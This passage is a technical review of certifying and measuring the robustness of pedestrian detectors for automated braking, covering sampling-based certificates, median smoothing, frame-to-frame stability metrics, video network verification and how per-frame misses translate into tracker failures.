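| G | 0 to 5 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| H | 20 to 25 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.67 |
| K | 34 to 40 | 0.40 to 0.65 | 0.43 to 0.49 |

Box H can outscore G and delete it, but this does no harm because H also matches the pedestrian. Box K is badly placed, but it cannot delete G because its score never reaches G's minimum of 0.70. The proof therefore holds at a required IoU of 0.5. The method can also report the highest IoU it can certify. Here that is 0.60, the IoU of H at its worst position, since H may replace G. If K's score could reach 0.72, K could delete G, the certified IoU would drop to 0.43, and the proof at 0.5 would fail.

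To find these numbers for real boxes, Liu and colleagues optimise over the box positions, sizes and scores within their ranges. They represent areas as products of variables and use yes-or-no variables for each maximum or minimum. Gurobi, a commercial solver, finds the lowest possible IoU by repeatedly halving an interval of candidate values and testing whether the shared area can fall below a given fraction of the union. The program first discards boxes that can't affect the result. Checking one object against all candidate boxes takes 4.9 seconds on average.

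The pseudocode in the paper's appendix does not match the definition of the safe set. When it looks for boxes that might delete G, it considers only those whose class is uncertain. In the table, all three boxes are always pedestrians, so the pseudocode would never compare them and would certify G at 0.90, even if K could outscore it. The experiments may have used a program that follows the definition, but anyone who implements the method should check this.

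#### Refinement

The sampled ranges bound each output number separately, so they allow combinations that the network may never produce. For example, the scores of G and K might always rise and fall together, so that K's score never exceeds G's. When the solver finds a harmful output within the ranges, the method estimates its distance from the nearest output the network can produce. If the distance exceeds a small tolerance, the method removes a ball of that radius around the harmful output from the allowed region.

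Estimating the distance is difficult because the outputs have so many dimensions that even thousands of samples may all lie far from a point the network can reach. The method draws 2,000 new copies and measures the smallest distance B and the largest distance A from the harmful output. It then uses

distance = max{ (B − C(A − B)) / (1 + 2C), 0 }

C is a correction that the method learns from 3,000 reference outputs, each compared with 10 other samples. For each reference output, the method divides the smallest distance by the difference between the largest and smallest distances, and C is the largest of these ratios. If B is 6, A is 7 and C is 2, the estimated distance is (6 − 2)/5 = 0.8, much less than 6. If C is 6 or more, the estimate is 0 and the method removes nothing.

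Each round of refinement weakens the guarantee. The ranges miss at most 0.99% of noisy copies, and one round may wrongly remove another 0.99%, which leaves the guaranteed 98%. The sampling's chances of failure add up in the same way, leaving 98% confidence. Liu and colleagues use one round, for a total of 30,000 + 5,000 + 2,000 = 37,000 samples per object.

An "unsafe" verdict is weaker than a counterexample from a complete verifier, because the algorithm also returns it when refinement ends without a proof. The safe set requires the same box to be good for every noisy copy. If one box detects the pedestrian in some copies and a second box does so in the rest, but neither passes the confidence threshold in all of them, the safe set is empty even though the pedestrian never disappears. This could matter for NMS-free detectors, where the high score can move between neighbouring candidates.

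### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues used eight networks, the medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11. They randomly picked 100 images, containing 527 objects, from COCO's validation set. They changed every pixel value by a random amount of up to one or two brightness steps (1/255 or 2/255). To check the certificates, they tested each object on a million more noisy copies. The table shows four of the networks at a required IoU of 0.5.

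| Network | Noise | Robust objects in the test | Share of these certified | Share of the other objects certified | Mean gap to the attack's IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1/255 | 374 | 95.7% | 1.3% | 0.52 |
| YOLOv3 | 2/255 | 365 | 85.8% | 0% | 0.48 |
| YOLOv5m | 1/255 | 354 | 96.0% | 2.9% | 0.42 |
| YOLOv5m | 2/255 | 344 | 92.4% | 0.5% | 0.48 |
| YOLOv8x | 1/255 | 385 | 95.1% | 0% | 0.49 |
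| YOLOv8x | 2/255 | 370 | 89.7% | 0.6% | 0.51 |
| YOLO11x | 1/255 | 390 | 94.9% | 2.9% | 0.49 |
| YOLO11x | 2/255 | 379 | 85.2% | 1.4% | 0.50 |

The method certifies most of the objects that withstand random noise. Between a quarter and a third of all objects were not robust in the noise test at 1/255. Doubling the noise added only 9 to 15 non-robust objects in these four networks, so the detector had probably missed most of those that failed at 1/255, or boxed them too loosely, on the clean image.

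Few objects that failed the test were certified. For YOLO11x at 1/255, the 2.9% is four objects. These certificates aren't necessarily wrong, because a certified object may fail on up to 2% of noisy copies, or 20,000 in a million. Liu and colleagues don't say how many failures made an object count as non-robust.

A single refinement round raised the certified IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average. The reported running times were 43 to 147 seconds on a server with eight graphics cards. RCPN took 444 to 618 seconds with a million samples, enough to support a guarantee of only 86% at 98% confidence.

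The gap between the certified IoU and the IoU under attack is harder to interpret. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image step by step in whichever direction most worsens the detection. Across all eight networks, the two IoUs differed by 0.42 to 0.53 on average at a required IoU of 0.5, and by 0.39 to 0.46 at 0.7. A certificate for random noise can lie above or below the result of an attack, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily a sign of a tighter bound, although Liu and colleagues treat it as one.

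The size of the gap suggests that this happened often. IoU can't exceed 1, so an object certified at 0.7 or more has a certified IoU at most 0.3 below the attack's value. Such certificates can't produce an average gap of 0.39 or more. Some of the gap may come from uncertified objects, and some probably comes from certified objects whose boxes the attack pushed far below their certified IoU. Another experiment in the paper, with different thresholds, gives gaps of only 0.07 to 0.16, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

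The same approach can check for false boxes or wrong classes if the safe-set step uses a different condition. The test for false boxes covered only 10 images, with three kinds of noise. It found no incorrect certificates, but the method failed to certify 8% to 14% of the robust cases.

### The dispute over soundness

Brückner and colleagues write that this method "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models", but they don't give an example of a wrong certificate. Under the strict definition of soundness, the criticism is correct for the YOLO results, because Liu and colleagues can certify an object even if some images in the perturbation set make it disappear. Liu and colleagues state that their guarantee is probabilistic.

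The remark about small models is more doubtful. Liu and colleagues also describe a refinement step for small networks that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the distance instead of sampling it, and they report using sound verification for a six-layer runway detector. But that network outputs a single box, so it does not use NMS.

Liu and colleagues defend sampling on practical grounds. They estimate that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO with 640-by-640 images. They also describe existing sound tools for detectors as limited to two or three convolutional layers and two or three fully connected layers. IoUCert has since handled networks with many more layers, but its largest images have 1/25 as many pixels as a 640-by-640 image, and its perturbations change the whole image through a single number, such as brightness. Neither work gives a deterministic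 proof for a full-size detector under independent noise on every pixel.

The two approaches could be combined. The safe-set argument is sound for any output ranges that contain all the real outputs. If a sound verifier supplied the ranges for a mid-sized detector, the same optimisation would give a deterministic proof that includes NMS and covers several objects. The ranges would be looser than sampled ones, so the proof would probably succeed only for small perturbations.

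#### What random noise says about the worst case

Testing with random noise gives very little information about the worst case, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. Suppose a box's score is a weighted sum of the n values in the image, with all weights of size w. If each value changes independently by a random amount between −ε and ε, the score typically moves by about wε√(n/3). An attacker who chooses the sign of every change can move it by wεn, which is √(3n) times as much. A 640-by-640 colour image has 1,228,800 values, so the ratio is 1,920. If noise typically moved the score by 0.0002, the worst case would move it by about 0.38, enough to push many boxes below the confidence threshold.

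A neural network isn't a weighted sum, so the real ratio will differ, but taking more samples doesn't close this kind of gap, because the chance of drawing an image close to the worst one is practically zero. A certificate based on a million samples would still allow rare failures, which are what an attacker looks for.

Liu and colleagues reply that a detector is acceptable in practice if it withstands common disturbances such as sensor noise with high probability, and that demanding complete robustness often greatly reduces accuracy. This is reasonable for a safety case that excludes deliberate attacks, as SOTIF does. The choice of noise then matters more than the number of samples. Independent changes of one or two brightness steps are a poor model of glare or motion blur, which affect neighbouring pixels together. The method works with any distribution that yields independent samples,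 so a team could sample realistic brightness and blur instead.

The 98% also refers to noisy copies of one photograph. It isn't an estimate of how often the detector finds pedestrians on the road, and a certificate for one image gives no information about an image with a different pedestrian.

### Median smoothing certifies a different detector

Chiang and colleagues proposed an earlier way to certify detectors in 2020, called median smoothing. It does give a guarantee against the worst case, but for an altered detector. The altered detector adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the original network on each copy and outputs the median of each box coordinate. *FS-IQA* (2025), which applies the technique to image-quality scores, restates the theorem. If an attacker changes the image by a total of at most r, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original outputs:

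lower percentile = Φ(−r/σ), upper percentile = Φ(r/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, and r is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The median copes well with the jump in NMS. Suppose NMS keeps box G in 60% of the noisy copies and box K in 40%, so the left edge is at 0 in 60% of them and at 35 in the rest. The median is 0. For r = 0.2σ, the percentiles are the 42nd and the 58th, and both are 0, so the smoothed edge can't move at all. For r = 0.5σ, they are the 31st and the 69th, and the upper one is 35. The certificate then allows the full jump. (A real calculation adds a margin because the number of copies is finite.)

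*Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, makes the same distinction for classifiers, where the certificate applies to the smoothed model. To use such a certificate, a car would have to run the smoothed detector, which takes 10,000 network runs a second at 1,000 copies per frame and 10 frames a second. Liu and colleagues' main argument for their own approach is that it leaves the network unchanged.

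The limit on total change is also small for large images. Changing every value of a 640-by-640 colour image by 1/255 gives r = 4.35. Even with σ at 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, r/σ is about 17, and sampling that far into the tail of the distribution would take an unrealistic number of copies.

Liu and colleagues calculate that smoothing would need about 3.9 billion samples in one setting, because σ there is six times smaller than r, which puts the lower percentile at about one in a billion. If σ equaled r, it would be the 16th percentile, and a few hundred samples would be enough to estimate it. In their comparison on 50 images with YOLO11x, median smoothing differed from the attack by 0.44 and 0.59 at the two noise levels, compared with 0.42 and 0.54 for their method. The differences between the two methods are small, and the measure is hard to interpret.

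#### Confidence filtering can invalidate a smoothing certificate

A confidence threshold can also invalidate a smoothing certificate if the calculation ignores the discarded results. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) analyses predictors that keep only some of their noisy results and report label probabilities among those alone. The paper isn't specific to object detection, but a detector with a confidence threshold has the same structure.

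Suppose a box passes the confidence threshold in 400 of 1,000 noisy copies of an image, and its label is "pedestrian" in 380 of those (95%) and "cyclist" in 20 (5%). The standard formula for classifiers is r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels. With these shares it gives a radius of 1.64σ. But the share of copies that pass the threshold changes with the image, and the formula doesn't account for this, so the certified region can contain images with a different label.

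Khilji and colleagues show that a certificate is valid if it is computed from the probability that a copy both passes the threshold and has a given label. In the example, these probabilities are 38% and 2%, which give a radius of 0.87σ. This certificate still covers only the label, whereas an object-disappearance requirement also needs proof that the box passes the threshold in enough copies to count as a detection.

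### Other certified defences from 2025 and 2026

Some certified methods defend against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker places in the scene to hide an object. The attacker can change the pixels in a patch by any amount, so proofs about small changes to every pixel don't apply. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker, which masks different parts of the image so that at least some masked copies no longer contain the patch, then runs an ordinary detector on the copies. A certification procedure determines whether ObjectSeeker will find a given object under any patch the attack model allows. The survey reports certified robustness two to six times that of earlier methods, with a loss of about 1% in performance on clean images.

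The certificate assumes a single patch, so it would not cover a street scene with two people wearing adversarial patches. ObjectSeeker's performance dropped considerably when *DisPatch* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, tested it on pedestrian images that mostly contained several patches.

Another approach is to train the detector so that simple bounds are tight enough for a proof. According to *LipSSD* (2026), Nirala and Sarkar trained a modified YOLOv2 runway detector this way in 2025 and certified it with interval bound propagation on 128-by-128 images. Brückner and colleagues class that network among the toy models that don't scale to realistic detectors. *LipSSD* describes an SSD detector designed to limit how much its output can change when the image changes. The paper tests the detector's robustness with attacks and states that it is not certified.

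## Measuring whether detections hold from one frame to the next

The proofs so far cover copies of one photograph altered by small amounts of noise, so they give little assurance about the next frame from a car's camera. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a light wall, pixels along the edge of her coat can change from 30 to 200 on the 0-to-255 scale. A perturbation set with an ε of 2/255 lets each value change by at most 2. The set also contains countless speckled images that a camera is very unlikely to record next.

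Frame-to-frame robustness is the stability of detections across these small natural changes in the view of an object. In the braking example, the car covers 1.39 m between frames, so a pedestrian 40 m away looks about 3.6% taller in the next one. A person would barely notice, but a change like this can push a box's score below the confidence threshold. No simple formula describes every frame that could come next, so engineers mostly measure this robustness on recorded video.

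### Same recall, different streaks

Take a labelled object that is visible in n consecutive frames. Let dₜ be 1 if a box that survives post-processing matches the object in frame t, and 0 if no box does. The object's recall is the average of these values, so it doesn't depend on their order. Other measures capture what recall leaves out:

- The flip rate is the share of neighbouring frame pairs in which the verdict changes, or (|d₂ − d₁| + |d₃ − d₂| + … + |dₙ − dₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1).
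- The number of breaks is how often the detector loses the object and later finds it again.
- The miss streaks are the runs of zeros, and the longest one matters most for a braking requirement.
- Jitter is the variation in the box's centre and size relative to the true box.

Suppose two detectors process the same 20 frames of one pedestrian, and each misses her in five. Detector A's misses are spread out, while detector B's are in five consecutive frames.

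| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frames | 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 | 8 to 12 |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| Flip rate | 10/19 = 0.53 | 2/19 = 0.11 |
| Breaks | 5 | 1 |
| Mean length of an unbroken run of detections | 2.5 frames | 7.5 frames |
| Longest miss streak | 1 frame | 5 frames |
| Five-frame windows with two or more misses | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

A is five times worse than B by flip rate, but B is worse by longest streak and by window count, the measure in the SMIRK requirements. Both detectors stay within the limits of the braking example, but at 10 frames a second B loses the pedestrian for half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 6.9 m.

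Comparing the flip rate with recall shows whether misses cluster. If a detector with recall r missed frames independently, its expected flip rate would be 2r(1 − r), which is 0.375 at 75% recall. B's rate is far below that, which suggests that its misses come in streaks. With independent misses, a streak of five or more misses would occur in fewer than 2 out of 100 such sequences.

A low flip rate alone doesn't show that a detector is good, since a detector that never finds the pedestrian has a flip rate of zero. The number of frames in a streak depends on the frame rate. At 30 frames a second, B's half-second gap would be a streak of 15 frames, so a report should give streaks in seconds as well as frames.

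### Zhang and Wang: stability as a separate quality

The flip rate and the jitter measures come from Zhang and Wang's *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016). They noticed that two detectors could have the same mAP on a video while one kept its box steady on a pedestrian and the other's box jumped around. They call the flip rate averaged over all objects "fragment error".

For jitter, they compare the predicted box (centre x_p, y_p, width w_p, height h_p) with the true one (x_g, y_g, w_g, h_g) in every frame:

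sideways offset = (x_p − x_g) / w_g

vertical offset = (y_p − y_g) / h_g

scale = √(w_p h_p / (w_g h_g))

shape = (w_p / h_p) / (w_g / h_g)

The centre error adds the standard deviations of the sideways and vertical offsets over the object's frames. The scale and ratio error is the same sum for scale and shape. Suppose a true box is 100 pixels wide and the predicted box alternates between the correct position and 10 pixels to the right. The sideways offset alternates between 0 and 0.1, so its standard deviation is 0.05. If the box is always 10 pixels to the right, the standard deviation is 0. Zhang and Wang deliberately left out constant errors because accuracy measures already count them.

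The distinction matters for a car that estimates distance from the height of the box. If the box is always 10% too short, the estimated distance is wrong but doesn't jump. If it alternates between the right height and 10% too short, the estimated distance to a pedestrian 40 m away jumps by 4.4 m in a tenth of a second, an apparent speed of about 160 km/h. Zhang and Wang give this as a reason to measure stability, since driver-assistance systems estimate time to collision from how fast the box changes.

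They add the three errors into one score and average it over all confidence and IoU thresholds. For verification, it is better to keep the errors separate, because a flip rate like A's 0.53 would far outweigh a centre error of 0.05 in the sum, and to calculate them at the thresholds the machine will use. The score also excludes boxes that match no real object, so a false box flickering on a lamp post does not affect it.

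They tested an older detector and a neural one, Faster R-CNN, on pedestrian videos and on cars from KITTI. They ran eight combinations of post-processing methods on 16 videos and found a relatively low correlation between accuracy and each of the three errors. A test that reports only mAP therefore largely fails to measure stability.

Weighted NMS, one of the methods, improved both. It averages the highest-scoring box with the boxes it suppresses, using the scores as weights. Boxes A and B from the first worked example, with left edges at 0 and 10 and scores of 0.90 and 0.80, would give a left edge at 4.7. Raising B's score to 0.91 would move the edge to 5.0, whereas standard NMS would switch from A to B and move it by 10 pixels. Another method copies boxes into neighbouring frames and was especially good at reducing flips, but it uses later frames as well as earlier ones, and a car deciding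 whether to brake doesn't have the later frames yet. The best combination cut the total stability error by 8% to 15%.

### Shankar and colleagues: the worst of twenty neighbours

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when a nearly identical neighbouring frame replaces the original. They took one frame from each video, along with the 10 frames before it and the 10 after, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four trained reviewers compared the frames in pairs and discarded about a fifth of them for noticeable differences in motion, background or blur. This left 3,139 groups of similar images, with a median of 20 neighbours each.

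Their measure, pm-k, scores a classifier on the worst frame of each group:

accuracy = 1 − (1/N) · Σᵢ max { error on frame b, for every b in group i }

The error is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, and N is the number of groups. As they point out, this is local robustness with a different perturbation set. The set contains about 20 real frames instead of every image within ε, so the test can check all of them, but the result doesn't cover unrecorded frames.

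Across 45 classifiers, the median accuracy drop was 16 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. For detectors, the study replaced each frame with the neighbour that gave the lowest average precision, then repeated the measurement scoring only the box's position, not its class. The detectors use ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 as their image networks.

| Detector | mAP, original frames | mAP, worst neighbours | Drop | Drop, position only |
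|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 79.4 | 63.7 | 15.7 | 10.6 |

Shankar and colleagues conclude that small natural changes cause errors in position as well as class. The results for the two Faster R-CNN models fit this conclusion well. For R-FCN, ignoring the class removed a third of the drop, so wrong classes probably contributed more to that model's drop.

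Training classifiers to resist artificial image changes helped little on neighbouring frames. Classifiers trained with added noise, blur or compression lost 15.6 and 16.6 points of accuracy on the two datasets, compared with 15.0 and 13.2 for ordinary training. A classifier trained to resist worst-case pixel changes lost less (12.4 and 10.4 points), but its accuracy on the first dataset's original frames was only 54.3%, against 67.5% for the ordinary one.

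The size of these drops needs careful interpretation, because scoring each group by the worst of its 20 frames is a harsh test. If a classifier got each frame wrong independently with a probability of 3%, it would fail on at least one of the 20 frames in 46% of groups. The measure also treats one bad frame in 20 the same as 20 bad frames, although a tracker would handle the two very differently. The results would be more useful for a safety requirement if they also included how many frames in a row the classifier got wrong.

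### What newer detectors and benchmarks report

Most benchmarks for YOLO detectors still score individual images, according to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, which covers models up to YOLO27. Three-dimensional detectors have a dedicated metric, the Stability Index, which measures changes in an object's confidence score, position, size and heading from one frame to the next. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024) applied it to detectors on Waymo's driving data in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*. They argue that neither mAP nor the usual tracking accuracy score can show these changes.

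Some recent work reports streaks directly, though much of it is not about driving. *Following the Flow* (2026) covers the detection of small objects with event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of full frames. It reports the mean length of unbroken detections and the longest run of misses, both as fractions of the time the object is present. The competing methods in its tests often detected objects in short bursts with frequent gaps. Detector B in the example above has a longest gap of 0.25 by this measure. That could be 5 frames out of 20 or 50 out of 200, so a braking requirement also needs the number of frames.

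*Beyond Region Memory* (2026), on finding the vocal cords in video from a throat camera, groups results by gap length, where a gap is an unbroken run of labelled frames in which the YOLO detector's IoU stays below 0.5. In one sequence, the detector starts correctly but becomes unreliable under glare, fast motion and changes in the tissue's shape, and trackers that depend on it drift or lose the target. Grouping by gap length would also be useful for driving data, because the gap lengths can be used directly to calculate what the tracker will do.

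*Albireo* (2026), a system for running video detection on small devices, calls a brief miss of a still-visible object "detector flicker" and attributes it to partial occlusion and changes in lighting, motion blur and changes in scale. The system bridges these misses by reporting a predicted box for objects it has already confirmed. In pilot runs, bridging gaps as long as 5 or 8 frames reduced accuracy because the system kept outdated boxes. Bridging can therefore hide short streaks of misses, but long ones require a better detector.

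### Flicker as a test without labels

The measures above that use dₜ need labels for every frame, which are expensive. But some errors can be found without labels. A car doesn't vanish from the road and return a tenth of a second later, so if a detector finds it, misses it and finds it again, the detector is wrong in at least one of those frames. A program can flag such sequences.

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned this idea into a general tool. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious a suspected error is. For flicker, it works as follows:

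1. The program gives each new box an identity and passes that identity on as the box persists from frame to frame.
2. The developer chooses a time T.
3. The program flags any identity that appears or disappears more than once within T seconds.

T determines which streaks the test can find. At 10 frames a second, detector B loses the pedestrian for 0.5 seconds. A T of 0.3 seconds would miss this gap. A T of one second would catch it, but would also flag a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van for 0.6 seconds. The program also has to recognise the object when it comes back. If the pedestrian has moved too far, her box gets a new identity and the flicker test doesn't fire.

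Kang and colleagues tried it on night-time street video, using an SSD detector trained on still photographs. They checked 50 randomly chosen flagged cases by hand. In 48 of them the detector had made an error, and in the other two the program had linked the boxes wrongly. Many detector errors have high confidence scores, so monitoring for low confidence would miss them. The assertions caught errors at up to the 94th percentile of confidence. For a missing box, the researchers used the average score of the boxes around it.

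Flagged frames can also improve the detector. The program fills in a missing box from nearby frames and uses it as a training label. Training on 1,000 extra frames, 750 of them flagged for flicker, raised the detector's mAP from 34.4 to 49.9 without any human labels. The comparison is with the original detector, so some of the gain may come from training on any street video, flagged or not.

A test with high precision can still miss many errors. A pedestrian whom the detector never finds causes no flicker, and neither does a false box that persists across frames. Tuning a detector to reduce flags could even make it worse, because a detector that reports nothing is never flagged. Flags are good for finding faults in large amounts of unlabelled footage, but the miss rate for a safety case has to come from labelled encounters.

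The footage must also have a high enough frame rate. Kang and colleagues could not use the flicker test on nuScenes, a driving dataset, because 2 samples a second was too few.

Camera motion can make a consistent detection look inconsistent. *PTC-IoU* (2026) estimates detection quality by pairing same-class boxes in neighbouring frames, with a minimum IoU of 0.5, and lowers the score for boxes without a partner. If a car turns and a pedestrian's 50-pixel-wide box moves 20 pixels sideways between frames, the two boxes have an IoU of 30/70, or 0.43, so they would not be paired even though the detector found her both times. Correcting for the camera's motion first would reduce this problem. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured the effect of a similar correction in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel.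 For one network on drone video, 30.3% of pixels changed label between sampled frames, and 26.2% still did after correction for the drone's movement, so most of the changes were not caused by that movement.

### Proofs for networks that take several frames

A network can also take several frames as input. In *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos* (2025), stacking three neighbouring frames raised a detector's mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 79.7 to 84.1 on crowded pedestrian video, while stacking five raised it to 81.9. The gain in mAP doesn't show that runs of missed detections became shorter. Each frame is part of up to three consecutive inputs, so a single frame spoiled by glare could affect three outputs in a row.

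Formal verification of multi-frame networks has so far concentrated on video classifiers, which give one label to a whole clip. Sasaki, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks*, introduced a set called VideoStar for this purpose. The NNV tool now includes it as VolumeStar, which VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar* defines as every video x of the form

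x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ, with Pα ≤ q

Here c is the recorded video, each v is a video that represents one way the input can change, and the α values set how much of each change to add. The constraint Pα ≤ q limits the α values. If every pixel value in every frame may change independently by up to ε, each pixel value has its own v, and each α lies between −ε and ε.

The verifier passes the whole set through the network. A convolution, which is a weighted sum over nearby pixels and frames, applies to c and each v separately and leaves the constraints unchanged, so this step is exact. At ReLU layers, the verifier has to split the set or approximate it, as in proofs about single images.

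*Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, 2026) quotes the VideoStar results for 16-frame clips of German traffic signs. VideoStar verified 91% of 215 clips at an ε of 1/255, 75% at 2/255 and 57% at 3/255, while the mean time per clip rose from 222 to 1,044 seconds. To rebuild this kind of data, Varghese and colleagues made each clip by repeating one photograph with small shifts and distortions, so the motion was artificial.

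Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) used *NNV3*, that year's release of the tool, to verify 7 of 10 four-frame clips of handwritten digits at each of the same three noise levels, in under 40 seconds on average. The tool gave no answer for the other three. Ten clips are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 93%. Memory and time grow with the number of frames and the image size. With independent noise on every value, the 14 frames of the braking example at 640 by 640 pixels in colour would need about 17 million separate v videos.

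Varghese and colleagues narrow the problem by assuming that the same change affects several frames, as a sticker on a road sign would. Suppose a neuron in the first layer gives one pixel the weights 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 in three successive frames. Independent changes of up to ε in each frame can change the neuron's weighted sum by up to (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1)ε = ε. A shared change can alter it by at most |0.5 − 0.4 + 0.1|ε = 0.2ε. Their method calculates this limit exactly for the first layer, then uses faster, looser bounds for the later layers.

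One of their networks sorts 30-frame driving clips into three steering directions at 32 by 32 pixels. At an ε of 0.01, they certify 84.2% of the clips, which is every clip the network classifies correctly, while CROWN-IBP certifies none. Their direct comparison with VideoStar is less informative because it uses a variant that samples points and, as they state, doesn't give a sound proof. They also report 99.98% for this variant at 1/255, which can't be a share of 215 clips because a single failure would lower the figure to 99.5%.

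A braking system needs a pedestrian to be detected consistently from frame to frame, which these proofs don't show. A video classifier outputs one label for the whole clip, with no boxes and no NMS, and it can get the label right even if the pedestrian is hard to see in half the frames. When a detector is followed by a tracker, the same network runs once per frame, and the tracker's memory extends beyond any fixed number of frames. NNV3 can verify a small YOLO detector, but only one image at a time and with a probabilistic guarantee. It doesn't yet support attention layers, so it can't verify transformer-based detectors such as DETR.

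VolumeStar also uses a different perturbation set, which varies only the noise added to a recorded video c. The movement between frames is part of c, so the proof would not cover the same pedestrian walking slightly faster.

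## Working out track failures from frame failures

A planner receives tracks, so a detector's miss rate per frame matters only through its effect on those tracks. Suppose a detector finds a visible pedestrian in 90% of frames. How often the tracker reports her too late depends on the tracker's rules and on how the misses are distributed over time. That distribution alone can change the rate of late reports from 1 in 2,300 encounters to 1 in 25.

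### The rules that turn detections into tracks

The tracker in the braking example reports a pedestrian after three matched detections in a row. An M-of-N rule can allow missed detections, because it reports a new track once at least M of the last N frames contain a match. M is the confirmation count. A 3-of-5 rule accepts the pattern found, missed, found, missed, found, which a three-in-a-row rule (3-of-3) rejects.

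Until a gap reaches the retention age, the tracker relies on prediction alone, which gets worse with time. If the pedestrian's estimated position and velocity have standard deviations of 0.1 m and 0.5 m/s when the gap begins, her predicted position after t seconds has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + (0.5t)²). That is 0.5 m after one second and 1.5 m after three. If she was walking at 1.5 m/s and stopped just as the gap began, the predicted position is 1.5 m off after one second. When the detector finds her again, she may be too far from the predicted position for the tracker to match the detection to her track.

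Some trackers also smooth a score over time so that one bad frame can't change a decision. A common method is the exponential moving average:

new average = α × old average + (1 − α) × this frame's score

With α = 0.9 and an average of 0.70, a frame with a score of 0.10 lowers the average to 0.64. If the threshold is 0.5, the track fails at the fourth such frame in a row. The average is also slow to rise for a new object. If it starts at 0 and the pedestrian scores 0.8 in every frame, it passes 0.5 only at the tenth frame, four frames before the deadline in the braking example.

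### If every frame were independent

Assume first that the result in one frame has no influence on the next. The chance that a 3-of-5 rule reports the pedestrian within her first five frames is the sum of three cases:

- found in all five frames: 0.9⁵ = 0.590
- found in exactly four: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.328
- found in exactly three: 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.073

The total is 0.991. The same formula gives the chance that a rule lets a false box through. The table uses an assumed probability of 0.05 per frame that a false box appears at one particular place, such as a lamp post. The last column shows how far a car at 50 km/h travels between the first detection and the earliest possible report, assuming 10 frames a second.

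| Rule | Real pedestrian reported within N frames | False box reported within N frames | Distance travelled before the earliest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single detection | 0.900 | 0.05 | 0 m |
| 2 of 3 | 0.972 | 0.0073 | 1.4 m |
| 3 of 3 | 0.729 | 0.00013 | 2.8 m |
| 3 of 5 | 0.991 | 0.0012 | 2.8 m |
| 4 of 5 | 0.919 | 0.00003 | 4.2 m |

Each extra detection required uses another 1.4 m of road and removes most of the remaining false alarms. Allowing gaps (3 of 5 instead of 3 of 3) adds no distance in the best case and makes a real pedestrian much more likely to pass, but it also accepts about nine times as many false boxes.

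The braking example allowed 14 frames and required three detections in a row. Let f(n) be the chance that n frames contain no such run. The sequence must begin with a miss, with one detection and then a miss, or with two detections and then a miss, so

f(n) = 0.1 · f(n − 1) + 0.09 · f(n − 2) + 0.081 · f(n − 3)

with f(0) = f(1) = f(2) = 1. This gives f(14) = 0.00044, or about one late report in 2,300 encounters. Ten misses in a row have a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. If these figures were right, a 90% detector would be more than good enough.

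### If one miss makes the next more likely

Misses in real video are not independent, because neighbouring frames are so alike. The simplest model of this has two states, "found" and "missed", and the chance of a miss in the next frame depends only on the current state. It needs three numbers:

1. The overall miss rate is 0.1, as before. A test measures it as one minus recall.
2. The chance that another miss follows a miss is 0.9 in this example. In recorded data it is one minus the number of streaks divided by the number of missed frames, so 0.9 corresponds to streaks that last 10 frames on average.
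3. The chance that a miss follows a detection comes from the other two. Over a long recording, streaks must begin as often as they end. They end in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of all frames, so they must also begin in 0.01 of them. Since 90% of frames are detections, the chance is 0.01/0.9 = 0.011.

Ten given consecutive frames are all misses if the first is a miss and so are the next nine. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.039, almost 400 million times what it would be if misses were independent.

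Misses can cluster even more strongly when some pedestrians are harder to detect than others. If the detector misses one pedestrian in ten in every frame and finds the other nine in every frame, its recall is also 90%. The table compares the three cases.

| | Independent misses | Two-state model | One pedestrian in ten never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3-of-5 rule succeeds in the first five frames | 0.991 | 0.902 | 0.900 |
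| Ten given frames are all misses | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.039 | 0.1 |
| No three detections in a row within 14 frames | 0.00044 | 0.040 | 0.1 |

A better confirmation rule can't improve the middle column much. The detector misses the pedestrian in all 14 frames with probability 0.1 × 0.9¹³ = 0.025, and no rule can report a pedestrian the detector has never found. These encounters make up more than half of the 4% with a late report.

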